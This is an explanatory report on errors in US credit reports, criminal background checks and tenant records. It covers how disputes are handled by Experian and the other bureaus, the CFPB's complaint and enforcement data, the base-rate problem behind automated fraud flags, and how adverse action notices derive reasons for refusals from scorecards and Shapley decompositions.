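For judging a right to dispute, the 20% is probably the best of the three figures, though it is not an exact count of errors. A bureau must change or delete a disputed entry if the furnisher doesn't confirm it in time, so some true entries disappeared because a lender failed to answer, which makes the 20% too high. But 56 participants got nothing changed and another 109 got only some of what they asked for. If they were right about the rest, the bureaus left real errors in place. The FTC's strictest count includes only the 97 people (9.7%) whose disputes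 all led to changes. If every allegation had been true, 11.6% of reports would have gained points, compared with the 6.6% that did.

These figures are weak evidence of how common errors in the borrower's favour are, such as defaults missing from a report. The associates warned participants that a correction could lower their scores, participants mostly disputed negative entries, and only 16 reports lost points.

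Errors that changed a score were more common among Black participants (29 of 133, or 22%) than white participants (86 of 775, or 11%). White participants were still less likely to have one after the FTC controlled for credit score, age, education and income. The FTC suspected that the difference came from what was in the files. Non-white participants had an average of 2.6 debts in collection, compared with 0.7 for white participants, and errors often occur in collection entries. The groups are small, and the FTC did not design the study to compare them.

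### The industry's count

A year earlier, the bureaus' trade association had paid the Policy and Economic Research Council (PERC), a think tank, for a study. PERC (2011) announced in a headline that less than one percent of credit reports had errors that could hurt consumers. In the study, *U.S. Consumer Credit Reports* (Turner, Walker and Varghese, 2011), 2,338 people checked 3,876 reports. About 0.5% of the reports moved to a better risk tier after a dispute, roughly a quarter of the FTC's rate.

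Part of the gap comes from who took part. PERC recruited from a market research panel and matched its sample to the census on age, income, race and similar traits, but it didn't know anyone's credit score in advance and ended up with too many people with good credit. On the VantageScore scale, which then ran from about 500 to 999, 53% of its participants scored above 800, compared with 42% of people with credit files. People with low scores tend to have more errors, or at least more negative entries to question. The FTC knew people's scores, so it sent extra invitations to low scorers and offered them $75 instead of $25.

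Both studies had a worryingly low response rate of about 4%. The FTC obtained anonymous credit data on about 24,500 people who had ignored its invitation and compared them with participants. The two groups had similar numbers of late payments and debts in collection. But participants had more than twice as many accounts already under dispute, which suggests that some joined because they suspected a mistake, and that would inflate the error rate. Participants were also younger and better educated than the general population, which probably pushed the rate down. The FTC expected the overall bias to be modest. It may be right, but the usual margin of error on the 26%, under three points either way, doesn't include any bias from the low response rate.

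The two studies differed more in how they treated errors that nobody disputed. PERC gave participants written instructions and left them to file their own disputes, and only about two-thirds of those who found a possible error confirmed filing one. The FTC's disputants had letters already written for them, and 91% confirmed posting theirs. In their 2013 comparison, Turner and colleagues recalculated PERC's results, assuming that people who never disputed would have had the same success as those who did. The share of reports with a higher score rose from 3.1% to 6.4%, almost the same as the FTC's 6.6%. The share moving up a tier rose to 1.2%, still well below the FTC's 2.2%.

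They conclude that the studies corroborate each other, and the studies do agree on the basic picture. But the adjustment is probably too generous. The Federal Trade Commission notes that 61% of the PERC participants who did not plan to file a dispute thought the error was too minor or were not sure it was an error.

An industry study from 1992 made a much bigger mistake by counting credit reports as accurate when nobody had checked them. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen looked at people who had been refused credit. Only 8% asked for their report, and 3% of those got the refusal reversed. Multiplying the two gives 0.24%, which became an estimate of how often a reporting error led to a refusal, even though the other 92% had never checked their reports.

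Even the FTC's method misses errors that a participant overlooks. Turner and colleagues suggest planting false entries in people's reports to see how many they catch, a good idea that apparently nobody has tried.

### Newer surveys

Later surveys have counted the errors people reported without verifying them. Ejaz (2021) told a congressional committee that 34% of nearly 6,000 volunteers for the magazine and advocacy group Consumer Reports had found an error in their credit reports, and that 11% had found one in their account information. In Consumer Reports' *Credit Checkup Improving the Accuracy of Credit Reports* (2024), the figures were 44% for any error and 27% for errors about debts.

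This does not show that credit reports got worse. The 2024 survey recruited partly through a different organisation, WorkMoney, and about a third of respondents had household incomes under $20,000. People who suspect a mistake are also more likely to volunteer. When Consumer Reports surveyed a representative sample in January 2021, 12% of those who had ever checked a report said they had found errors, and a similar survey in October 2023 found 11%. These lower figures depend on people's memories and on how carefully they read a long document without expert help.

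Complaints to the CFPB about errors rose from about 165,000 in 2021 to 431,000 in 2023, but complaints can rise because more people have learned how to complain, so it is hard to tell whether accuracy has changed since 2012.

In the 2024 survey, a quarter of the 4,308 respondents said they could not get their report at all. An error in the records can be the reason. One woman failed Experian's identity check because the questions were about her ex-husband and his new wife. The bureau had apparently mixed up their details, which kept her from seeing the file.

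### Background checks and tenant records

Employers and landlords buy criminal records from private companies, and these records seem much less reliable than credit files. Lageson and Stewart (2024), in *The Problem with Criminal Records*, compared the official state records of 101 people with two private reports on each person, one from a background-check company regulated by the Fair Credit Reporting Act and one from an unregulated "people search" site. Of the regulated reports, 60% listed at least one charge that was not on the state's record, and 90% omitted at least one charge that was.

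According to *Systemic Failures in Background Check Reporting Is Ruining Lives and Costing Billions of Dollars*, Accurso's account of the study, the state records contained 1,323 charges. The regulated reports missed 672 of these and added 472 others, so about 42% of the charges they listed did not match the official record, compared with 73.5% for the people-search sites.

The main problem is matching records to the right people. States identify people by fingerprints or Social Security numbers, whereas private companies often match on a name, a birthday and a state. One man lost a job over someone else's conviction for assaulting a police officer. The two shared a name and birthday, and three of the last four digits of their Social Security numbers matched. Another man had two drug charges on his state record, but his background check added 78 more charges, including convictions for armed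 robbery and arson.

Legal aid organisations in New Jersey had referred all 101 participants, and people whose records cause them trouble are more likely to seek legal aid. Everyone in the sample had been charged with an offence at least once. The study therefore can't show how often a person with a clean record is assigned someone else's conviction. It also uses the state's record as the standard for accuracy, although clerks make mistakes too.

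The missing charges matter to employers, but a right to dispute won't reveal them. The private reports listed no charges for 24 of the participants, who had little reason to point out the omission.

Tenant-screening reports combine credit files, criminal records and eviction cases, so they can contain errors from all three. Porton, Gromis and Desmond (2021), in *Inaccuracies in Eviction Records*, examined 3.6 million court records from 12 states. On average, 22% were ambiguous about how the case had ended or misrepresented the tenant's history. There seems to be no comparable count of errors in the finished reports or in the scores that screening companies derive from them.

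Combining sources raises the error rate per person even if no source becomes less accurate. Turner and colleagues give the example of ten furnishers that each have a mistake in their records for 1% of their customers. If the mistakes are independent, nearly 10% of people with an account at all ten will have at least one mistake in their combined file. With 50 sources, it would be about 40%. The same arithmetic applies to hiring software that gathers data on applicants from across the internet.

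### Automated flags

Michigan's unemployment agency had one of the worst error rates on record. In October 2013 it introduced MiDAS, a system that checked benefit claims against employers' wage records for signs of fraud. MiDAS sometimes spread a worker's pay evenly over a quarter, so someone who earned all her money in January and lost her job in February could appear to have been working in March while she claimed benefits. The system sent a questionnaire to her online account, which she might no longer check, and could find her guilty of fraud if she didn't reply. The agency then demanded the money back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount.

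When the agency reviewed 22,427 of the fully automated cases, it found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong. By 2017 it had reviewed about 40,000 such cases and found that 85% of the findings were wrong. In about 22,600 further cases, where staff had played some part, 44% were wrong. These are percentages of the people accused. The percentage of all claimants whom MiDAS falsely accused would be far smaller, and confusing the two would make almost any flagging system look much better or much worse than it is.

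Many of these claimants could have recognised the error if someone had told them that MiDAS had averaged their earnings, because their payslips would show when they had earned the money.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions used an algorithm to choose which housing benefit claims to review. In a pilot, 64% of the claims it flagged involved a wrong payment. In regular use the share was between 34% and 37% a year, according to figures that the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained in 2024. About two-thirds of the people flagged were therefore receiving the right amount, almost twice the share in the pilot, which over three years meant some 200,000 unnecessary reviews. A higher error rate may be tolerable for reviews than for fraud penalties, because a review is much less serious.

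### When the danger is rare

Most of a test's flags can be wrong even if the test is good. Suppose 100 people in a population of a million are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging only 1% of everyone else. It flags 90 dangerous people and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is right.

In general, let b be the share of people who are dangerous (the base rate), s the share of dangerous people whom the test catches, and f the share of harmless people whom it wrongly flags. The chance that a flagged person is dangerous is then

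bs / (bs + (1 − b)f).

With b = 0.0001, s = 0.9 and f = 0.01, this comes to about 0.9%. A vendor could truthfully advertise the same test as 99% accurate, since it classifies about 990,000 of the million people correctly.

Catching all 100 dangerous people would hardly help, because the 9,999 false flags would remain. For half the flags to be right, the test could wrongly flag only about one harmless person in 11,000. Human review helps, but perhaps less than people might hope. If reviewers cleared 95% of the harmless people flagged and kept every dangerous one, about 500 harmless people would still be on the list with the 90 dangerous ones.

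Loan defaults are far more common than violence, so lenders have an easier task. If 5% of a million borrowers would default, the same test would correctly flag 45,000 of them and wrongly flag 9,500 borrowers who would repay.

Even when targets are rare, most alerts can be correct if the system wrongly flags very few people. London's Metropolitan Police reported ten false alerts out of roughly 2,000 from its live facial recognition cameras in the year to September 2025, after scanning more than three million faces. But the cameras only match faces against a watchlist. An officer can check a match within minutes by asking for identification, while no one can check on the spot whether a stranger will become violent.

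Some of the 9,999 would find a false fact in their files, such as another person's assault conviction, and could show that it was not theirs. Others would find only true facts that gave a misleading impression. For example, if a chatbot company flagged a crime novelist for asking about poisons, she would recognise her own questions. She could explain why she asked them, but a poisoner could give the same explanation.

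The rest would find nothing wrong. The model has correctly measured the ways they resemble dangerous people, and may even have been right to estimate their risk at one in a hundred. Each knows that she is harmless, but the 90 dangerous people would also say that they are harmless. Even with perfect records, most of the false flags in a case like this could be Freiesleben and colleagues' third kind of mistake, a correct estimate about someone who turns out to be an exception.

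People also cannot find some input errors by checking their own files. The FTC's study could not detect cases in which a bureau sends a lender the wrong person's report, because a borrower who asks for her own file may get the right one. To find the error, she would need to see the copy the lender received.

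## What happens when people dispute their credit reports?

When someone disputes an entry, the credit bureau usually asks the lender or debt collector that supplied it whether it is right, and accepts the answer. This corrects mistakes introduced between the supplier and the bureau, but does little about mistakes in the supplier's own records. People whose disputes fail can complain to the CFPB, the federal regulator. The bureaus have granted far more of these complaints in some years than in others, roughly in line with how much pressure the regulator was putting on them.

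### From a letter to a three-digit code

Suppose a woman owes a credit card company $5,000 and can't repay it. The company agrees to take $3,000 and write off the rest, and she pays. A year later, her Experian report still shows $2,000 overdue. She has the settlement letter and a bank statement, so her dispute should be easy to resolve.

The law gives Experian five business days to notify the card company and 30 days to finish investigating, unless it gets an extension. Experian must also pass on all the relevant information she sent. The CFPB's *First Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Redress, Disgorgement, and Civil Money Penalties* (2025), filed in its lawsuit against Experian, describes what happens next. Experian denies wrongdoing and no court has ruled on the facts, but all three big bureaus use the same basic procedure.

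Experian handles more than a million disputes a month. If the woman mails her letter, an agent first decides whether her documents are conclusive enough to change the report without asking anyone else. This settles only a minority of disputes. For the rest, the agent fills in a one-page electronic form and sends it to the card company through e-OSCAR, a web platform that the bureaus share. The form identifies her, shows the account as it now appears on her report, and gives a three-digit code for the type of dispute. It sometimes includes a short written description, and the agent can attach her documents.

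Code 010, "Settlement or partial payments accepted", fits her case. According to the CFPB, Experian's agents use it for disputes that arrive by post or phone, but Experian's website doesn't offer it. If she files online, she has to choose "Account paid in full", which the website tells people to select even if they settled for less. Experian then sends the card company code 106, "Disputes present/previous Account Status, History". The company learns that she disputes the account's status, but not that she says it agreed to a settlement.

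Disputing in writing or by phone doesn't guarantee the right code either. The CFPB alleges that when people said they had paid an account, agents sent the code for "Claims account closed", even if the report already showed the account as closed. It also alleges that agents used a catch-all code, meaning the consumer had not given a specific reason, for people who had given one.

The wrong code would matter less if her settlement letter always went with it. Experian's policy is to attach such documents, but the CFPB alleges that agents sometimes leave them out. The complaint gives no rate for either failure.

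### The furnisher checks its own records

A clerk at the card company looks up the woman's account and sends Experian a two-digit code to confirm the entry, change it or delete it. The two companies usually have no other contact about the dispute. If the card company recorded the settlement but the error arose when the figure was sent to Experian, the clerk will see the mistake at once. But if nobody recorded the settlement, the clerk will find $2,000 outstanding, because the clerk is checking the same record that produced the false entry.

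A bureau can't keep an entry that nobody confirms, so the woman wins her dispute if the card company never replies. If the company wrongly confirms the entry, she will probably lose. The CFPB alleges that Experian regularly accepts companies' replies without looking further.

Experian allegedly did this even when its own files contained evidence for the consumer, such as a record of the settlement payment. It also accepted replies that made no sense, such as ones where the overdue balance was larger than the whole debt, or where the consumer had supposedly first missed a payment a month after paying the balance down to zero. Experian sometimes altered such figures by fixed rules to make them look consistent, without asking the furnisher which one was right.

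Sometimes an entry stays on a credit report even after the company that reported it agrees with the consumer. Between June and December 2020, lenders tried to remove people they had wrongly reported as joint users of an account, and Experian's automated system rejected some of these corrections. Agents then reviewed the cases by hand but left the error in more than 1,700 files.

The CFPB also alleges that Experian forwarded more than two million disputes late between January 2018 and October 2021, or about 4% of the total if it was already receiving a million a month. The CFPB says Experian separately deleted more than 100,000 disputed entries without investigating them. It then processed those disputes after the 30-day deadline and put some of the deleted information back on the reports of people who thought they had won.

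The bureaus have few people for this work. TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes that covered 38 million entries in 2021, according to the news organisation ProPublica (2026). That is about 222,000 entries per worker, or one every half-minute of the working year. A single dispute can cover several entries and software presumably handles many of them, but 171 people could not have read more than a small share of the supporting documents carefully. TransUnion says it has added staff since then but does not say how many.

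In the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2023), two of the three bureaus reported cutting the staff who handled complaints and disputes, even though complaints were rising. Equifax attributed its cut to automation.

### The reply

Experian must send the woman the result within five business days of finishing its investigation. The CFPB's complaint reproduces some of its letters. In one type, the outcome is "Processed", which Experian defines as either updated or deleted. In another, the outcome is "Updated", but the "before" and "after" versions of the account are identical. Experian had four definitions of "Updated", some of which meant that it had changed something other than the disputed information. Someone who gets such a letter may not know whether the dispute succeeded or what further evidence to send.

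A correction may also be temporary. If the card company deletes the entry and later sells the debt, the new owner can report it again under its own name. The CFPB alleges that Experian's checks block a deleted entry only when the company that first reported it tries to restore it. Experian could catch many of the entries restored by other companies by comparing the balance, the original creditor and the date of the first missed payment with those of the deleted entry.

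The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2022) quotes a fraud victim who got a false address removed from a credit report in 2017. The credit bureau put the address back in 2020, removed it again after a complaint to the CFPB, and had put it back again by 2021.

### What became of the failed disputes

In the FTC's 2012 study, about one in five participants got an error changed. In 2015 the FTC published a follow-up survey of 121 people from that study who still had at least one unresolved dispute. Of these, 37 (31%) now accepted that the information was correct, while the other 84 still thought that at least some of it was wrong.

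Half of those 84 people (42) planned to give up, while 38 planned to continue and four were undecided. So about a third of the whole group planned to abandon a dispute they still thought was justified.

The survey recorded what people believed, and some of the 84 may have been mistaken. Thirty-seven people changed their minds, which suggests that bureaus are often right to refuse a dispute, although some of these people may simply have been tired of arguing. But everyone in the study had expert help with their disputes, and people without it probably give up sooner. One couple told the CFPB that they had paid a $220 bill they didn't think they owed, to end the matter. They said it still lowered their credit score by more than 60 points.

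The FTC found that removed entries came back in only two cases, about 1% of the people whose reports had changed. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be three times as high, and the FTC may have missed debts that collectors bought and reported later. Still, the finding suggests the reappearing entries in the CFPB's lawsuit are not typical.

### Complaints to the regulator

Someone whose dispute fails can complain to the CFPB, which forwards the complaint to the credit bureau. Under a 2003 law, the credit bureau must review complaints from people who appear to have already disputed the information, and must report what it did. The CFPB calls these "covered complaints". The credit bureau has up to 60 days to respond and chooses the label for the outcome. "Relief" usually means it changed the report. If it doesn't change the report, it normally closes the complaint "with explanation".

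The FTC ran the programme before the CFPB existed, and forwarded far fewer complaints. Between 2004 and 2007, the bureaus reviewed more than 17,000 disputed items and resolved 10,600 of them as the consumer had asked. That success rate is high, given that the bureaus had already refused most of these consumers once. Either many of the first refusals were wrong, or the bureaus were more willing to give in when a federal agency was asking.

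The bureaus reported relief in nearly 25% of covered complaints in 2019, but in under 2% in 2021. The CFPB traced the fall to the standard replies the bureaus began sending in the spring of 2020. For about half of covered complaints, the bureau replied that it suspected a third party was involved and would do nothing more. For another 30%, it said it would treat the complaint as a dispute, and the CFPB never learned the outcome. All three bureaus were soon closing complaints in under ten days on average, whereas Equifax and Experian had previously taken more than three weeks.

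The bureaus made this change before most of the increase in complaints, so the increase can't have caused it. The pandemic might explain a few bad months in 2020, but it can hardly explain all of 2021.

The CFPB published these findings in January 2022 and issued guidance later that year on investigating disputes properly. The bureaus' replies improved. The CFPB found that in 2022 TransUnion reported relief in most complaints and Experian in nearly half. Equifax reported none, but its letters to consumers suggested that it was making corrections at a similar rate and labelling them differently. The bureaus probably would not have granted so many complaints in 2022 if nearly all of those in 2021 had been worthless.

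### Two bureaus stopped granting relief and one did not

Pressure from the regulator decreased in February 2025, when Russell Vought, the Trump administration's acting head of the CFPB, ordered staff to stop nearly all work. ProPublica analysed the CFPB's complaint data for the following months and found that the three bureaus had diverged.

| Bureau | Position with the CFPB | Share of complaints that ended in relief |
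|---|---|---|
| Equifax | Settled in January 2025, paying $15 million and accepting a consent order on disputes | No similar decline |
| Experian | Defendant in a lawsuit over disputes since January 2025 | Nearly 20% in 2024, under 1% in 2025 |
| TransUnion | The CFPB approved a similar action in July 2024 but never brought it | Steady until summer 2025, then about half the earlier rate by October |

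In a consent order, which is a binding settlement, Equifax agreed to improve its online dispute form, stop relying on faulty information from creditors, and stop automatically dismissing people who raise the same problem again. It must comply for five years.

The comparison is useful because the bureaus work under the same law and receive complaints through the same website, often from the same people. In the CFPB's 2022 analysis, more than 85% of covered complaints came from consumers who had complained about more than one bureau. One Texan complained about a fraudulent account and got relief from Equifax but not from the other two. If the complaints had simply become worse, Equifax's rate should have fallen too, so Experian and TransUnion probably changed how they handled complaints.

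It is less clear why they did so. With only three companies, the difference could have some other cause. The Equifax order does not specifically mention complaints to the CFPB, and Equifax had about a year to make many of the changes. TransUnion's rate didn't drop until months after Vought took over. TransUnion may have taken time to conclude that nobody would punish it, but it says it changed how it handles complaints from third parties and now redirects those with too little documentation to an internal channel. Some of the missing relief may be happening there, where outcomes are not public.

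Experian doesn't quite fit the theory that legal pressure makes bureaus grant relief more often. The CFPB was suing it throughout 2025 over its handling of disputes, yet Experian's relief rate fell the most. A binding order may influence a company more than a lawsuit from an agency that is pulling back. Experian's rate may also have been falling for some time, since the CFPB put it at nearly half in 2022 and ProPublica put it at nearly 20% in 2024, though the two figures may not cover the same set of complaints.

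"Relief" is also a poor measure of accuracy, because a bureau could provide it for every complaint by deleting whatever people disputed, including real defaults that lenders want to know about. The data can show that a bureau became less responsive, but not how many of the complaints it rejected were valid.

Even so, the enforcement explanation is fairly convincing, because relief rose after the CFPB criticised the bureaus in 2022 and fell at two of them after the agency withdrew in 2025.

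A consent order didn't guarantee a good investigation. Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, found her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan on her credit reports. Her credit score fell by about 85 points. She disputed the debt twice with the bureaus, then complained to the CFPB in June 2025. All three bureaus, including Equifax, replied that they had verified the debt as hers, but they didn't address her documents. In December she wrote again by certified mail and enclosed a letter from the loan's account manager confirming she was not responsible for the debt. TransUnion replied with a postcard saying it didn't believe she had sent the dispute.

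Sheppard sued the bureaus in January 2026. In a follow-up article, ProPublica (2026) reported that TransUnion had settled shortly after her story appeared, while Equifax and Experian were still contesting the case.

### The case against Experian

The CFPB filed its lawsuit against Experian on 7 January 2025, less than two weeks before the change of administration. The new leadership asked the court to pause the case while it reviewed the claims, but the judge refused in March, according to Law360. The agency later dropped six other enforcement actions over credit reporting but continued this one, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026).

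In May 2025, Judge Michelle Williams Court held that the CFPB had sufficiently alleged that Experian failed to send furnishers complete records of disputes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Experian Must Face Biden-Era Suit Over Consumer Data Disputes* (2025). Since then, the two sides have spent much of the case arguing over whether the agency sued too late. Experian's side had agreed to suspend the time limit, but the agreement named a different Experian company. Orrick's *District court allows CFPB's amended FCRA claims to proceed* (2025) explains that the judge let the case continue in October because the CFPB had plausibly alleged that both sides left out the right company by mistake. Experian then denied the allegations and demanded a jury trial.

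The current complaint, from August 2025, repeats the main allegations about investigations, result letters and reappearing entries. According to the CFPB's case page, *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*, the judge struck out some of Experian's defences in January 2026 and the two sides were still gathering evidence. The CFPB first told Experian in October 2021 that it was investigating the company. More than four years later, no court had decided whether Experian's investigations of disputes were adequate.

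If the CFPB stays inactive, no other federal agency is ready to take its place. The FTC's *Fair Credit Reporting Act Efforts to Promote Consumer Report Accuracy and Disputes* (2020) explains that the commission shifted its focus to other companies after the CFPB began supervising the three largest credit bureaus in 2011. The FTC can sue the bureaus but has no power to inspect them routinely. State attorneys general can also sue, and so can consumers, as Sheppard did.

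### Credit repair firms, bots and filters

The bureaus say many of the complaints are illegitimate and blame credit repair companies, which charge people to challenge negative entries and sometimes promise to remove accurate ones. According to market research cited by the CFPB, the United States has as many as 46,000 credit repair businesses, most of them sole proprietorships. The agency says many credit repair companies charge illegal fees or mislead customers. In July 2025 Experian argued that the vast majority of recent complaints were illegitimate and that it should not have to answer each one.

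*CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (Berry, 2026) reports that the CFPB received 6.6 million complaints of all kinds in 2025, up from 3.2 million in 2024. By ProPublica's count, more than four million of the 2025 complaints were about credit reporting. The dispute rules give credit repair firms a reason to send as many disputes as possible, because a firm that disputes enough true entries will get some of them removed when a furnisher fails to answer.

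But the bureaus' filters have also caught real complaints. According to one standard reply, a complaint counts as the work of a credit repair company if several consumers share its email address, or if its wording resembles that of at least 20 others within 45 days. These rules could catch a married couple with a joint email account, or people who copy a model letter, such as the sample dispute letters the FTC publishes.

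The CFPB tested the filters by looking at complaints from people it could identify as unique sources. Only a third of these people got a reply that dealt with their problem, and Experian sent a standard reply to nearly 44%. The three bureaus reached very different conclusions about which complaints were suspicious. A House subcommittee also concluded that the filters were too broad and dismissed legitimate concerns.

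The bureaus may not know who has already complained to them. When the CFPB asked whether a consumer had previously disputed the same issue, TransUnion answered yes for 69% of covered complaints in 2018 but only 7% in 2020, while Equifax answered yes for 70% in 2020. Since most people had complained about more than one bureau, the CFPB concluded that the gap between the two companies probably came from their procedures.

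That makes a recent change to the CFPB's website worrying. In February 2026, a week after receiving a letter from the bureaus' trade association, the CDIA, the agency added three warnings that people must click through before they can complain. The warnings tell people that the bureaus may ignore them if they haven't first disputed the entry directly. According to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Duckworth, Kim, Blunt Rochester Press Credit Reporting Companies on Abandoning Consumers* (2026), they also tell people that premature complaints impede the system for those who followed the process correctly. The CDIA says that misuse made the warnings necessary and that a similar notice appeared briefly around 2012. But if a bureau can't reliably tell who has already disputed an entry, it will ignore some people who have.

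The CFPB announced further changes on 24 June (PYMNTS, *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge*, 2026). Filing a complaint now takes more steps, according to Gerstner's *The CFPB Has New Rules for You to Make Complaints* (2026). The extra steps may deter a person on her third attempt more than a company whose business is filing complaints.

### Disputes written with AI

*From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) summarises research by Sang and Bae which found that consumers increasingly use ChatGPT to draft their complaints. The language of these complaints differs measurably from that of others. It is less clear how much AI has contributed to the recent surge in complaints. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) covers 687,241 complaints to the CFPB, but only up to August 2024, before the total doubled.

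Chen (2026), in *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold*, reports that the researcher Chris Schmitz attributes the rise to ordinary people who finally had the tools to complain. The CFPB instead blames bots and credit repair firms. Both explanations could be partly right, since the same tools help a person with a real error and a company that wants to dispute everything. The article doesn't say when the rise began or how to tell ordinary people apart from the customers of credit repair firms.

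AI makes it harder to tell who wrote a complaint from its wording. Two strangers who ask the same chatbot for help may send similar letters, which could then be flagged by a filter that looks for repeated language. A credit repair firm can avoid the filter by asking a chatbot for many different versions. Bureaus could check the evidence instead, for example by looking for the payment that a settlement letter describes.

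A chatbot could help the woman with the settled card debt by finding the settlement letter among her papers, pointing out that the "before" and "after" pictures are identical, and drafting another dispute when she is ready to give up. But a well-written letter won't help much if an agent summarizes it as code 106 and leaves out the attachment.

The bureaus could use AI as well, to read the documents people send and question furnishers whose answers are inconsistent. This would make a proper investigation much cheaper. But the CFPB warned in 2023 that companies can also use automation to save themselves work while creating more for consumers.

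## Do adverse action notices tell people why they were turned down?

An American lender that turns down an applicant must give its main reasons, but it doesn't have to give the facts behind them or explain how they counted against her. She may learn that "length of credit history" was a problem without learning that the lender has her oldest account listed as two years old instead of twelve. If the lender uses a machine-learning model, two reasonable methods for identifying the main reasons can pick different ones for the same refusal. There is also little evidence that notices lead many people to check their records.

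### Two laws, one letter

Two federal laws require the notice, and a lender can satisfy both with one letter. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and in 1976 Congress added the duty to give reasons. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires different details when a company acts on a consumer report. The table draws mainly on the comparison in *Adverse Action Notice Compliance Considerations for Creditors That Use AI* (Dankworth, Gesser and colleagues, 2023).

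| | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Fair Credit Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must send it | A lender that refuses credit, closes an account or worsens its terms | A lender, employer, landlord or insurer that acts against someone partly because of a consumer report |
| Reasons | The specific principal reasons, or word that she can ask for them | If the company used a credit score, usually up to four "key factors" that lowered it |
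| Score | Not required | The score, its date, its source and the range of possible scores |
| Where to turn | The federal agency that oversees the lender | The credit bureau, for a free report and a dispute |
| Deadline | Usually 30 days after a complete application | None |

She has 60 days from receiving the notice to request the free report, as Credit Plainly's *Adverse Action Notice* explains.

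The letter may therefore contain two lists of reasons that don't match. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant with a decent credit score because she changed jobs last month. The key factors behind her score might be her card balances and a late payment, while the reason for the refusal is her short time in the job. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the lending rule, states that listing the key factors does not satisfy the duty to give reasons for the decision. But an applicant who sees both lists could easily try to fix the problems on the wrong one.

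Under the lending law, a lender does not have to give reasons if it offers a smaller loan than the applicant asked for and she accepts it. The law does not treat this as a refusal, even if an error in her file caused the smaller offer.

Congress had two main hopes for the notice. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the 1976 Senate report's argument that lenders would be less likely to discriminate if they knew they had to explain their decisions. The senators also expected a "pervasive and valuable educational benefit" for people who learned where their credit fell short. Regulators and courts later emphasised that the notice also lets people correct a lender's mistakes.

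An adverse action notice can deter discrimination even if the applicant never reads it, because an examiner can compare the stated reasons with the lender's files. But it can teach her something only if she understands the reasons, and it can help her correct a mistake only if it leads her to the incorrect information.

### What the lender can leave out

The official interpretation requires the lender's reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender can't just tell the applicant that she missed its pass mark or fell short of its internal standards. It can't blame an incomplete application if it had enough information to decide. If one fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggers automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that fact. If an applicant passed the scoring stage but a loan officer then refused her, the reasons must come from the loan officer's review.

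The lender has much more freedom in how it describes those factors. It doesn't have to explain how or why a factor hurt the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The Senate had more in mind in 1976, when its example of a useful reason was the applicant's "short residence in the area". The lender must name a factor such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan, but it doesn't have to explain the connection.

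The lender doesn't have to give the figure it has on file either, so a notice that cites "length of residence" could be based on a correct record of nine years at an address or a mistaken record of nine months.

The free credit report fills this gap only if the error is in the credit bureau's file. If the lender bought information from another kind of company, she can ask what type of information it was, but the lender may not have to name the source. But from January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to show customers the data that AI used to refuse them a loan, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026).

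Notices don't have to give a fixed number of reasons, but the official interpretation advises that more than four are unlikely to help. A short list is easier to read, but *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), a study of how language models explain denied requests, points out that it can mislead. An applicant who learns only one of three disqualifying reasons may fix that problem, reapply and be turned down again. The study recommends naming every reason or stating that more than one applies. Its readers were language models, so it can't show how people would react, but stating that more than one reason applies would add only a sentence to the notice.

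### How a score becomes a list of reasons

A traditional credit scorecard gives points for each factor and adds them up. To find the reasons for a refusal, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with an average and looks for the biggest shortfalls. The reasons it finds depend on whose average the lender uses.

Suppose a lender scores applicants on three factors and requires 128 points. An applicant gets 30 points for credit use (the share of her credit limits she has borrowed), 20 for the age of her accounts and 50 for payment history. Her total is 100, so the lender turns her down.

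| Factor | Applicant | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit use | 30 | 40 | 10 | 60 | **30** |
| Account age | 20 | 38 | **18** | 42 | 22 |
| Payment history | 50 | 52 | 2 | 54 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 130 | 30 | 156 | 56 |

Her main problem is account age when she is compared with people who barely passed, but credit use when she is compared with all applicants. The answers differ because people who barely pass also tend to borrow heavily against their limits, so her borrowing looks fairly ordinary among them. The official interpretation allows both comparisons, and any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either one.

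If the lender lists both factors, the choice of comparison hardly matters. But a real scorecard may have a dozen or more factors for only four places, and then the comparison can determine which ones the applicant never hears about. The interpretation forbids lenders to leave out a principal reason, but the method determines which reasons count as principal.

The choice of comparison can also determine whether she finds a mistake. Suppose her file still shows the full balance on a card she has paid off, and the correct figure would earn her 60 points for credit use instead of 30. Her true total would then be 130, enough to pass. A lender that gives one reason and uses the first comparison would tell her about account age, and she might never check the card. The second comparison would direct her to the right entry, but only by luck. If the error were in the age of her accounts, the first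 comparison would be more useful.

### Reasons from machine-learning models

With a scorecard, the lender can at least see how many points each factor contributed. A machine-learning model may sharply lower an applicant's score for a high card balance if her credit history is short, but not if it is long. When factors interact this way, no single figure is the correct measure of how much the balance lowered her score.

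Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to divide up the blame, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. Nair and colleagues describe the method in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022). It adapts the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing a group's winnings fairly among its members. The lender starts with the profile of an approved applicant and changes one factor at a time to match the refused applicant, recording how much the risk score rises at each step. Because the order can affect the result, the method averages over every possible order. If s is the risk score, x the refused applicant and b the approved profile, the contribution φ of factor g is

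φ(g) = average over all orders of (s after changing g − s before changing g),

and the contributions of all the factors add up to s(x) − s(b), the whole difference between the two people. The score is on the log-odds scale, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted chance of default.

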